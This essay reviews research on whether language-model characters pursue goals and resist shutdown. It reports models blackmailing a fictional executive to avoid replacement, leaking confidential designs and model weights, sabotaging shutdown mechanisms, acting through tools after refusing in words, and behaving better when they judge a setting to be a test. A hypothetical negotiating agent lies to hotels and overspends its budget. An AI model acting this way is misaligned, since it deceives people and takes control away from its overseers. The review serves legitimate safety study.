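Habits from training may interfere with a goal even when the prompt states it outright. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in simple mazes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of each maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole map throughout, so it didn't need to explore or remember what was behind a wall.

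The model chose an optimal move about 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids (7×7) and about 79 percent on the largest (15×15). Rotating the map, mirroring it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the goal guided the model's moves, rather than a preference for going up or left.

The researchers then added keys:

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
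|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| The key is there but the door is gone | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths with no key | 75.5% | No key to pick up |

The model had no trouble with the key when it needed it, so it could pursue one aim for the sake of another. But it also tended to go after keys that did nothing. In the maze without a door, 75 percent of its wasted moves took it closer to the key, though it made few of them. When two paths were equally good, a model with no preference between them would have picked up the key about half the time.

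It is less clear that the useless keys did any harm. The two-path maze had 100 pairs of runs, so a difference of four percentage points in success could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. If so, the model's behavior depended on both the instruction to reach the goal square, which lasted for one maze, and an attraction to keys that would still be there in the next.

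The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. About 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many mistakes therefore seem to come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

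The model also showed traces of planning. A probe of its activity just before it began to reason could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, against about 0.1 percent for guessing. But changing the activity at a single layer didn't change what the model did, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probes detect. These results come from one small model in one type of puzzle, and a larger model might ignore the keys.

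### What the model brings to every role

A similar mixture appears when models play people. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a character's description contributes from what the model would do anyway. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each somewhat past the middle, and described the main characters in detail, including their motives, relationships and private knowledge. One model then played the whole main cast from there, while other models managed the setting and the minor characters. Nothing directed the plot. They repeated this with six different models playing the leads, which produced 240 continuations.

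Another language model, acting as judge, picked out the consequential choices in each continuation, 3,846 in all. The researchers then replayed each choice without the character's description, leaving only a name, a location and factual memories. The judge rated the original and replayed actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line by means such as force, threats, theft or deception. It also decided which steps the description called for, without seeing what the character had done.

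The characters stayed consistent through each story. In interviews spread over the story, their average scores for knowledge, relationships and personality were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical character's scores didn't decline. This consistency depended on the software supplying the character's description throughout. In a comparison with GPT-5.5, the model at first inferred much about its characters from the story alone, but its portrayal drifted from the original characters as the text grew.

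The descriptions changed the characters' choices much less often. In about three choices in four, the model without a description already acted within the range that the description called for. The description moved the action to a different step that suited the character in only 7 to 18 percent of choices, depending on the model. When the choices with and without the description differed, the one made without it was more often milder. One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so at every interview. But when her description called for force, she backed down, as the model also did without the description.

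The stories tended to stall as a result. Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolve their central conflict. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' continuations she neither accepts nor refuses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the description determines who a character is and the model determines how far the character will go, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Writers resolve conflicts partly because audiences expect it, and a simulation doesn't have to meet that expectation. The same models also managed the setting in every continuation, which may explain some of the flatness the continuations share. And the experiment doesn't separate what post-training added from what the models learned in pre-training.

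The caution also offers less protection than it seems to. When a description called for crossing a line, the character crossed it about 80 percent of the time, but the model still crossed it at 66 percent of those same points without the description. A model's natural restraint would therefore often fail an operator who relied on it to keep a fictional villain within limits.

If these results carry over to the carpet school, Kemal would know his debts and prices perfectly but still let customers go a little more easily than his prompt calls for. If the school later added a horse dealer or an estate agent, that character would probably be mild in the same way.

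### Characters that rewrite their own descriptions

The software in these simulations kept each character's personality fixed. If it instead let characters revise their own personalities, a change in one context could last into later ones.

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a world of this kind in *MICROVERSE*. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, who lived in a desert and died if they ran out of water. Each had a permanent description of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy it could edit. Whenever a character had recorded enough important memories, the model saw both versions and could revise the copy. The software then put both versions in the prompt for each later decision.

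In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised his description five times in one run without completing a trade.

In a second set of three runs, each 40 steps long, the researchers varied how much had to happen before a character could revise itself. Only eight of the 75 characters revised themselves: five at the lowest threshold, two at the middle and one at the highest. The ruthless characters gained two boundaries protecting other people at each of the two lower thresholds, and none at the highest.

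Ng and colleagues avoid interpreting this as the assistant's good nature reasserting itself when it plays a villain. Their method records how characters describe themselves, which may differ from how they act and from any values the model has. Showing a model an old and a new description of the same person may also prompt it to tell a story about moral growth. Many characters died before they could revise anything. The researchers also haven't yet run a comparison without the assigned personalities, which they would need before attributing the change to post-training.

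The set-up still shows how a character's goal could outlast the context in which it arose. A sentence that the model writes at step 40 can be part of its instructions from step 41 onward. If that sentence stated a new ambition instead of a new scruple, it would last in the same way, without any change to the weights.

### Which goals return in the next conversation

How long a goal lasts depends mainly on where the system keeps it:

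| What steers the character | Where the system keeps it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| An aim in the prompt, such as selling a carpet | The context | With the conversation, unless the operator uses the prompt again |
| An aim that arises during the conversation | The context | With the conversation |
| An aim that the model writes into a saved file | The surrounding software | When the software stops loading the file |
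| A preference or habit from training | The weights | When the developer retrains or replaces the model |

Drexler's limit on time requires a run to end and leave nothing behind for the next. Aims in the prompt meet this requirement. Preferences in the weights also meet it, if it is taken literally, because a conversation doesn't change the weights and the next one has no record of the last one's progress. An assistant that would rather solve a dice problem than plan a poisoning has that preference in every conversation, but it can't resume a project from an earlier one unless it saved notes or left some other trace in the world that it can find again.

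A preference that recurs across conversations can still have a large total effect. Suppose the company behind the carpet school's model had trained it to keep people talking, and this lengthened the average lesson by two minutes. Over 100,000 lessons, that would take more than 3,300 hours of people's time. This could happen even if every lesson ended on schedule and no character was aiming for the total. A time limit on each lesson would limit the extra time but leave the habit in place, and people would probably notice the habit only by comparing many conversations.

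Replacing the model may not completely remove such habits, because text about earlier chatbots enters the pre-training data of later ones. Marks and colleagues think this text already influences the characters that current assistants play.

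## What changes when a character's words can operate tools?

Suppose the carpet school connects Kemal's service to a payment system, and the model writes that he has charged the learner four hundred and twenty for the smaller carpet. In the earlier lesson, that line would have been just part of the game, but if the software now treats it as an instruction, the payment system takes the money from her account.

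In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues write that when a character's words can operate tools, the line between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". They imagine a chatbot that deceives someone into sending real money to a real bank account. The victim would lose the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

### The argument from effects

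Their remark can be spelled out as an argument:

1. A model writes a tool call as it writes dialogue, one token at a time, from whatever is in its context.
2. The software that carries out the call may check its format and its permissions, but it has no way to check whether anyone meant it.
3. The call therefore has the same effect whether it comes from an agent with a goal or from a model portraying one.
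4. Whether a service is bounded depends partly on its effects.
5. So a service doesn't stay bounded just because its character's goals are fictional.

For example, the prompt might describe a payment tool that takes an amount and a recipient. When the model writes the tool's name and fills in both fields, the surrounding software recognises the format and sends the order to a bank, which checks the account and the balance and moves the money. The software then adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model continues from there.

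Pretending usually protects people because everyone involved knows about it. An actor who signs a cheque on stage owes nothing, since the other actors, the audience and the bank all treat it as a prop. A payment program processes a character's order like any other. A payment made in character is also a real payment, just as a chess move made in character is a real move, if a valid order reaches the bank from an authorised account.

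The argument doesn't depend on whether a character's goals are fictional, and it doesn't show that a character with tools will misuse them. A model might even be more careful when its output has consequences, and experiments can test this.

### A hotel booking in four stages

Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday use of AI, where the bounded task is making reservations. Imagine a hotel-booking service whose operator has told the model to play Pell, a negotiator who never accepts a first price and hates to lose. A traveller wants three nights in Lisbon for at most 600 euros and needs an answer by six o'clock. The Hotel Aurora is asking for 720.

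At first the service returns only text. Pell drafts messages, and the traveller decides which to send. One draft falsely claims that a rival hotel has offered 540 euros, so she deletes it. All three limits hold because the task ends with a booking or at six o'clock, the software caps the number of drafts, and the service changes only the text on her screen. But the limit on effects depends on her judgement, because she could have sent the lie.

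Next, the operator lets the service send email. The same false claim now goes straight to the Aurora, where a clerk believes it and offers 590. The task still has an end, and the limit on time and resources holds as long as the software caps the messages and stops the run at six. But the limit on effects is now very loose, because Pell can write to anyone with an email address and nobody can unsend the messages. If he asks nine other hotels to hold a room while he haggles, each may turn away another guest.

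Then the operator adds a payment card. Pell pays a non-refundable deposit of 100 euros at a rival hotel so that he can truthfully tell the Aurora he has an alternative. The Aurora lowers its price to 560 euros, and the traveller pays 660 in total. The run still ends at six, but the service has exceeded the budget that was part of its task. A card with a ceiling of 600 euros would have kept the spending within the budget whatever Pell wanted. He could still have paid the deposit, though, which would have left too little for the room.

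Finally, the operator gives the service a file of notes that it keeps between runs. Pell records that the Aurora gave in after the third email and that he should start lower next time. A week later another traveller asks for a room, the software loads the note, and Pell resumes his campaign against the Aurora. Each booking is still a finite task, and each run ends on time and has its own budget. But the task is no longer episodic, and nothing limits how much the campaign can harm the hotel or the travellers over many runs.

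Pell's personality and the model's weights stay the same throughout, but the tools the operator connects to the model determine what his stubbornness can affect. The false claim he makes in the first stage is harmless if the traveller deletes it, but becomes a real deception when the software sends it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse one in its reply and still carry it out with a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models mock tools in settings such as a drug company or a school, then asked for things the rules forbade, such as the records of patients in a trial. In some runs, every model refused the request in its final answer after it had already made the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the prompt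 told the model to check that each request was authorised.

These cases are less strange than they sound because Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal on the model's last message, after its tool calls had finished. A model may have fetched the records and then refused to pass them on because of what they contained. With real tools, it would still have opened them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same order in open-weight models, which issue the call and then refuse in text.

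In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests in separate conversations, once as plain chat and twice with tools available. Among the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call under an ordinary tool prompt ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it was, because it made a call on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

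The comparison is imperfect because the tool prompts named the tools to use and the chat prompts did not mention them, so the wording changed along with the model's ability to act. However, Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal, and in four of the five models it was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by leading the model to make no call at all instead of a safer one. The weakened refusal signal therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

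Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, had suggested why this kind of gap might appear. Training from feedback works well for text because raters judge what they want to improve. An agent also acts in the world, and judging its sentences may not shape its actions equally well. Developers can score tool calls too, or hope that refusals learned in text will carry over to tool calls. In a small trial, *Before Retrieval Begins* found that training on 80 written refusals reduced harmful calls in some models but made two others stop using the tool for harmless requests too.

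Most of these tests measure whether a model will help a user do something forbidden. Pell's case is a little different because he has a goal to protect, and doing harm may be the way to protect it.

### When harm is the only way to keep a goal

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this situation directly. They wrote 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harmful acts, from sending a routine message under a colleague's name to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing each goal with each act gave 252 conflicts in which the model could either do the harm and keep its goal, or refuse and lose it. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from Alibaba, on various forms of these conflicts.

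In the simplest form, the prompt stated the conflict in a few lines and the model answered with a single letter. The researchers read the model's raw scores for the two letters. If *d* is the score for the harmful answer minus the score for refusal, then

P(harmful answer) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

They also had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used the answers to place each goal on a scale of importance and each harm on a scale of severity. A simple formula then predicted *d* fairly well:

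*d* ≈ *a* + *b* × importance − *c* × severity,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. It explained about 56 percent of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Adding a term that let a goal's effect depend on the harm hardly improved the prediction. In other words, a more important goal pushed the model toward harm by roughly the same amount whatever the harm was. If characters behave in the same way, an operator who tells Pell that a discount matters more than anything else is doing more than setting his tone.

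#### From a choice to a tool call

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the model would act on a chosen letter. They inserted either the harmful letter or the refusing one into the transcript as the model's own answer, then asked for a tool call. The prompt told the model it was free to reconsider. It made the harmful call about 98 percent of the time after the harmful letter and about 3 percent of the time after the refusing one.

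In this experiment the model's actions matched its words almost perfectly, which seems to contradict the studies of refusal. The results may differ because here the answer was already in the context when the model wrote the call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusals that came after the calls, and Gupta and colleagues took refusals from a different conversation. A model continues the text in its context, so a refusal can restrain only the calls that follow it in the same context.

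#### What a story and a tool each change

The researchers then turned 94 of the conflicts into single-turn fictional scenarios. In one, an AI assistant has to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes. An outside panel will switch it off at 16:30 unless the panel receives a file containing the company's model weights, which no outsider is allowed to have.

When the model still had to answer with a letter, the stories shifted its choices strongly toward refusal. On average,

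*d* in the story ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × *d* in the short version.

A conflict with even odds of harm in the short version would have odds of less than one in a thousand in the story. The stories are also longer and contain more facts than the short versions, and either difference could have caused the drop. The result doesn't show that a model is more careful when it is told a scenario is fiction, because the researchers invented the scenarios but their published prompt doesn't tell the model so.

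Next the model had to describe in free text what it would do, or do it with a tool call. It chose the harmful option in 47.8 percent of the free-text answers and 73.8 percent of the tool calls. A second language model sorted the responses into three groups: the model did the harm, it refused and accepted the loss of its goal, or it did neither. The last group includes asking a person to decide, finding a harmless alternative and never reaching the conflict.

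The overall harmful rate is then a product of two numbers:

harmful rate = share of responses that resolve the conflict × harmful share of those responses.

A response resolves the conflict if the model either does the harm or refuses to. A low harmful rate can therefore mean that the model usually refuses or that it rarely reaches a decision. The table gives the resolution rate and the harmful rate for the one-turn scenarios and for three longer versions in which the model worked through a simulated mailbox. Some of the figures are calculated from the differences that Jaipersaud and Creager report.

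| How the model met the conflict | Resolved it | Harmful share of those | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, answer in words | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| One turn, tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, harmful act named in the prompt | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, harmful act left to infer | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, facts left to find as well | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

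In the one-turn scenarios, switching from free text to a tool call barely changed the share of conflicts that were resolved, but it made harm much more common among them. Part of that increase may come from the prompts. The free-text prompt invited the model to refuse or escalate, whereas the tool prompt offered refusal only as one setting of one of five tools. The tool prompt also included a line about how a "target-harm attempt" would count. To measure the effect of the tool format itself, the tool prompt would need to make refusal as prominent as the free-text prompt does.

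The story about the outside panel suggests that the wording of an act also matters. When the model picked from lettered options, it almost never chose to "transfer proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outside party". When it answered in words, it chose the same act all ten times, once describing it as sending a "checkpoint bundle" to the panel's evidence mailbox. This is only one scenario, but a model may refuse an act when it is described harshly and perform it when it is described blandly, as Pell would probably describe his false claim by calling it a negotiating position.

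#### Why the lowest rate is not reassuring

The three mailbox versions gave the model the same messages, tools and goal. In the first, the messages were already open and a note described the harmful act as the only way to keep the goal. The second left out the note. The third also left out the note and made the model open the messages itself. In that version, the rate of harmful acts fell to 2.8 percent.

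An operator could not conclude from that figure alone that the model was safe, because 84 percent of those runs reached no resolution. In one, the model listed the inbox, opened a message unrelated to the threat and reported that no action was necessary. If it had read all the mail, it might have refused or done the harm.

A more capable model that reliably found the facts could have a higher or lower harmful rate than this one. We can't tell which from the runs that reached a decision, because they may not be typical. For 25 of the 94 conflicts, no run in this version reached a decision. Refusal became more common among the resolved runs, but that trend was no longer statistically clear when the researchers allowed for possible differences in goals and harms.

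There are other reasons to be cautious about the figures. One of the researchers labelled 30 of the mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 25. In the version where the model had to infer the harmful act, they agreed on only six of ten, partly because the judge had counted some polite requests as threats. The tools were simulated, and the mailbox prompts told the model so.

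The prompts also assigned a goal without giving the model much of a character. Pell's wish to win would come from his prompt too, so the results are relevant to him. But they don't show whether a proud negotiator would go further than a plain assistant with the same goal. Testing that would require changing the personality while keeping the goal and tools the same.

### The route through people

A service without tools can still have effects if people act on what it writes. The traveller might have sent Pell's false claim because he had convinced her that every guest bluffs.

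Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current models can be. In four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three, they discussed a British policy question and rated their agreement before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, each a semifinalist or better in a leading international contest. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

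Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing when their partner had made something up.

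In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable. But even a short-lived effect may matter for a service's limits, because a single decision can have lasting consequences. The charity keeps the first donation even if the donor wouldn't give again, and a traveller who pays a deposit may not get it back if she changes her mind an hour later.

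The study shows that confining a character to "text on a screen" can be a weak limit on its effects, especially if the character aims to change the reader's mind. It doesn't show that a character will persuade people for its own ends, since the researchers told the models to persuade and chose the strategy for them. The participants were also volunteers in paid surveys, and each could give away at most a pound.

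It also suggests that limiting resources can help. Making the AI's replies shorter and slower reduced its influence, although it remained about as persuasive as the coached debaters. An operator could impose this limit without knowing the character's goals, but a cap set for policy debates might do little to restrain a character that can achieve its goal in one sentence.

### Is the deployment at fault?

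A defender of bounded services could reply that none of this shows that the model is an agent, and that if Pell wastes a traveller's money on a deposit, the operator is at fault for giving Pell a card with too few restrictions.

Many security specialists describe the problem this way. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, traces damaging actions to tools with too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It does so whatever caused the model's error, such as a false statement the model invented or a malicious instruction hidden in a document. In OWASP's usage, a developer grants a system agency by connecting it to tools. On this view, Pell's stubbornness would be one more source of bad output that the deployment should have been able to withstand.

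The reply is right that harm is poor evidence of agency. An ordering program with a misplaced decimal point could buy a hotel ten thousand towels, and nobody would think it wanted them. But the argument from effects was that Pell's being fictional doesn't keep the service bounded, not that he was an agent in any deeper sense. Someone who blames the deployment has already accepted that the service overstepped.

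The reply is less convincing if it means that an operator can ignore the character and think only about permissions. Permissions determine what a system can do, but not how often it does it. In Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox experiments, the model always had the same tools, but its rate of harmful behavior ranged from 2.8 to 45.3 percent depending on what the prompt revealed. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls didn't measurably reduce how often models attempted them.

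Goal-directed behaviour also makes a system harder to limit than a faulty program. The ordering program will repeat its mistake until somebody fixes the decimal point. If the bank declines Pell's card, however, he might email the clerk and ask the hotel to invoice the operator. The operator had capped the card and had good reasons to let him send email, but hadn't considered what he could do with email once the card was declined. To guard against random faults, it may be enough to ask how likely each one is. When a character keeps looking for other ways to reach its goal, the operator also has to ask whether any combination of permitted actions would get around a limit.

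Finally, calling a deployment badly limited assumes that a better-limited one could still do the job. This is often true for payments. The operator could give Pell a card that works only for the hotel the traveller has chosen and only up to 600 euros. It is much less clear for email. A negotiator must be able to tell a clerk about rival offers, and permission to send email lets it describe false offers as well as true ones. The operator could have the traveller approve every message, but then the service would again only draft text.

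## When a model resists being shut down or replaced, is it acting out a story?

The simplest limit on a service is that someone can switch it off. The operator enforces Pell's six o'clock deadline by stopping the run, so the deadline would mean little if Pell could get around that. Researchers have seen language models express a desire to survive, disable a shutdown mechanism and threaten the person who planned to replace them, mostly in simulations with invented people.

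There is decent evidence that models sometimes treat a shutdown as part of a story and sometimes as an obstacle to a task, but much less that they have a general wish to keep running. Knowing this helps prevent resistance, but doesn't make it less harmful when it happens.

### Four explanations of one act

Suppose the operator tells Pell at five o'clock that it will switch him off at half past and bring in a newer negotiator. The traveller still has no room. Pell files the message where nobody will look and goes on haggling with the Aurora. He might do this for any of four reasons:

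- The model is imitating fictional AIs. Its training text contains many stories in which a machine learns that people are about to switch it off and fights back, and Pell's afternoon has begun to resemble one.
- It is pursuing its task. The traveller needs a room by six, and Pell can't book one after the operator has switched him off.
- Its instructions are unclear. The prompt says to get a room, a later message says to stop, and nothing says which takes priority.
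- It has a lasting preference to continue, acquired in training, which would show up in any role it played.

Several of these could be true together, since a fictional AI that fights back usually has a mission to protect. But they predict different things when an experimenter changes the situation:

| Explanation | Change the story | Change the instructions | Make the setting seem real |
|---|---|---|---|
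| Imitation of fictional AIs | Resistance falls if the scene is dull, or if training adds stories of AIs that behave well | A rule helps, though a dramatic plot may override it | Hard to say, since characters in stories also take their world to be real |
| Pursuit of the task | No change while a shutdown would still block the task | Resistance stops if the task is finished or the prompt ranks stopping above it | Little change |
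| Unclear instructions | Little change | Resistance stops once the prompt says which order takes priority | Resistance falls if the model had taken the shutdown for part of a puzzle |
| A lasting preference to continue | Resistance appears in dull scenes too | Resistance appears even without a task, and may return wherever the rules leave a gap | No change, or a rise if the model hides the preference in tests |

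A rule that puts stopping first should work whether the model was confused or determined to finish, so an experiment that only adds such a rule can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Talk of survival

The early evidence concerned what models said. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, even though developers use that training to make chatbots behave better.

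*Role-Play with Large Language Models* treats a model's resistance to being shut down or replaced as role-play. Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human, and humans generally want to live, so a model that continues human-like dialogue will often say what a frightened person would say. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his if it had to pick one.

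This explains why such remarks occur but not why further training made them more common. The training may have strengthened a character who happens to talk this way, which would fit the persona selection model. We also can't use the finding to tell the four explanations apart, because the model could express a desire without giving anything up, and there was no shutdown to resist.

Shanahan and colleagues usefully ask what such a character would be trying to preserve. It might be the hardware, every running copy of the program, one conversation, or a saved state that somebody could restore later. A person threatened with death doesn't face this choice. If the character cares only that its work continues, a successor with the same goals should satisfy it. Researchers at Anthropic later tested a case of this kind.

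### The executive with a secret

In the experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model called Alex handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle, planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they removed the gentler options. In their scenario, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive in time. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two of their own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

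They then varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and a goal in the model's prompt. That goal was usually to serve American interests. In the tests with only the threat of replacement, the model had no special goal, and according to the emails, its successor would have the same priorities but perform better. The tests with only the conflict used a different scenario, in which the model could leak confidential designs to a supposed rival firm that shared its goal, and the emails included a guarantee that nobody would shut it down.

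The researchers tested 16 models, with 100 runs for each model in each condition. These six show how much the models differed:

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
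| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as task pursuit predicts. It blackmailed Kyle when the replacement threatened its goal, but not when it had no goal to defend. It also leaked the designs almost every time, although its own survival wasn't at stake.

Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed Kyle in 86 percent of runs even when its successor would have carried on the same work. In their written reasoning in this condition, some models claimed that self-preservation was critical, some assumed that their removal must be bad for the company, and some didn't believe Kyle's account of the successor. Anthropic suspects several causes.

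In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. So the models weren't just using any compromising secret they came across, such as the affair in this scenario. But this control does little to test whether they were imitating stories, because removing the threat and the conflict also makes the scenario less like a thriller. The researchers mention Chekhov's gun, the principle that a story should use whatever it puts on display, as a possible reason why the models used the affair.

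Explicit prohibitions helped only partly. In versions with both motives, instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 percent. Those instructions seem clear, but they did not include a rule that the company's right to replace the model outranked the model's goal.

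The model's goal also mattered. In the leaking scenario without a threat of replacement, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, and its leak rate ranged from 2 percent, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 percent, when it was to promote individual autonomy. One fixed motive would be unlikely to produce such a wide range. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the goal they borrowed from this experiment ranked near the middle of their model's scale of importance, so a more important goal might well lead to more harm than Anthropic measured.

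### When the model says the case is real

In the version with a threat of replacement, the researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it called the setting real in 21.4 percent and an evaluation in 64.8 percent, and didn't commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real, compared with 6.5 percent of those it called an evaluation.

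This gap counts against the idea that the model was willing to blackmail Kyle because it knew he didn't exist. It is much weaker evidence against imitation, because a character in a story can also say that the events are real. The model may have been playing a character when it called the setting real, and may have returned to being the assistant when it called it a test. But a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking would produce the same gap.

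Another difficulty is that the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said, rather than assigning some runs to seem real and others to seem artificial. Whatever inclined the model toward blackmail in a given run could also have inclined it to say the case was real.

The notice itself, which asked the model to think about whether it was in a test, prevented most of the blackmail. The percentages imply that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 16 percent of the 500 runs with the notice, or at most 30 percent if it did so every time it took no clear position on this question. Without the notice, the rate was 86 or 96 percent, depending on the goal conflict.

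A more direct experiment would change the setting without relying on the model's opinion. Researchers could bury the same facts in months of dull, believable email. The model should then blackmail less if it was imitating a story, but more if it tends to behave well in tests. The researchers would have to check that the model had found the facts, since Jaipersaud and Creager's model often didn't.

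### The maths problems and the shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues (2025), at Palisade Research, used a much plainer setting. A model was working through maths problems when it saw a notice that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. It sometimes did this even when the researchers had warned it in the prompt that such a notice might appear and told it to comply.

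Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied the same setting in *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it resisted and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated that complying with a shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the prompt instead asked for a shutdown only after the problems were finished, the models complied perfectly.

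The reasoning also contained something like a story, though not one about survival. Gemini often treated the whole exercise as a puzzle whose real task might be dealing with the shutdown notice. One of the researchers compared it to an escape room, where a warning that taking the key will end the game sounds like part of the game.

Readers of the report made two good objections. One pointed out that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, since someone taking a quiz who has agreed to give up his pen on request wouldn't try to hide it. Another argued that the new wording shows only that models currently give more weight to explicit instructions than to the reasoning that a shutdown would stop them from finishing their task. They may still reason that way, and an operator can't write a prompt that forbids every harmful shortcut this could lead to.

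One of the researchers replied that a model might resist because a shutdown would interrupt its particular task, or because training has left it seeking to preserve itself in any situation. He argued that the maths experiment gives evidence only of the first kind of resistance, and that operators can control it by stating in each prompt that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else. His critic answered that the risk is about the same if the model works out again in every conversation that staying on would help.

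The critic is right that resistance doesn't require a lasting goal. But the models' compliance after the last problem matters for a bounded service. It fits Drexler's denial that a bounded task gives a system reason to secure its own existence. The models did, however, resist a shutdown that came before the end of the task. A bounded task gives a system no reason to run forever, but it can give it a reason to keep running until the task is done, and the operator may most want to stop it before then.

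A member of the Palisade team has since agreed that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task, not from an overall motive to survive. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how worrying such a drive is.

### Changing the stories a model has read

If models resist because they imitate fictional AIs, giving them different fiction should change their behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They think that Claude Opus 4 and its contemporaries blackmailed people because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. In their view, when such a model was acting alone with access to email and someone working against it, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what its pre-training suggested an AI would do next.

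One piece of evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A lasting preference in the model's weights shouldn't depend on the name, but the difference makes sense if the name Claude evokes the character the model learned in safety training. However, the rate of misbehavior was still quite high under the name Claude, and the test didn't involve a shutdown.

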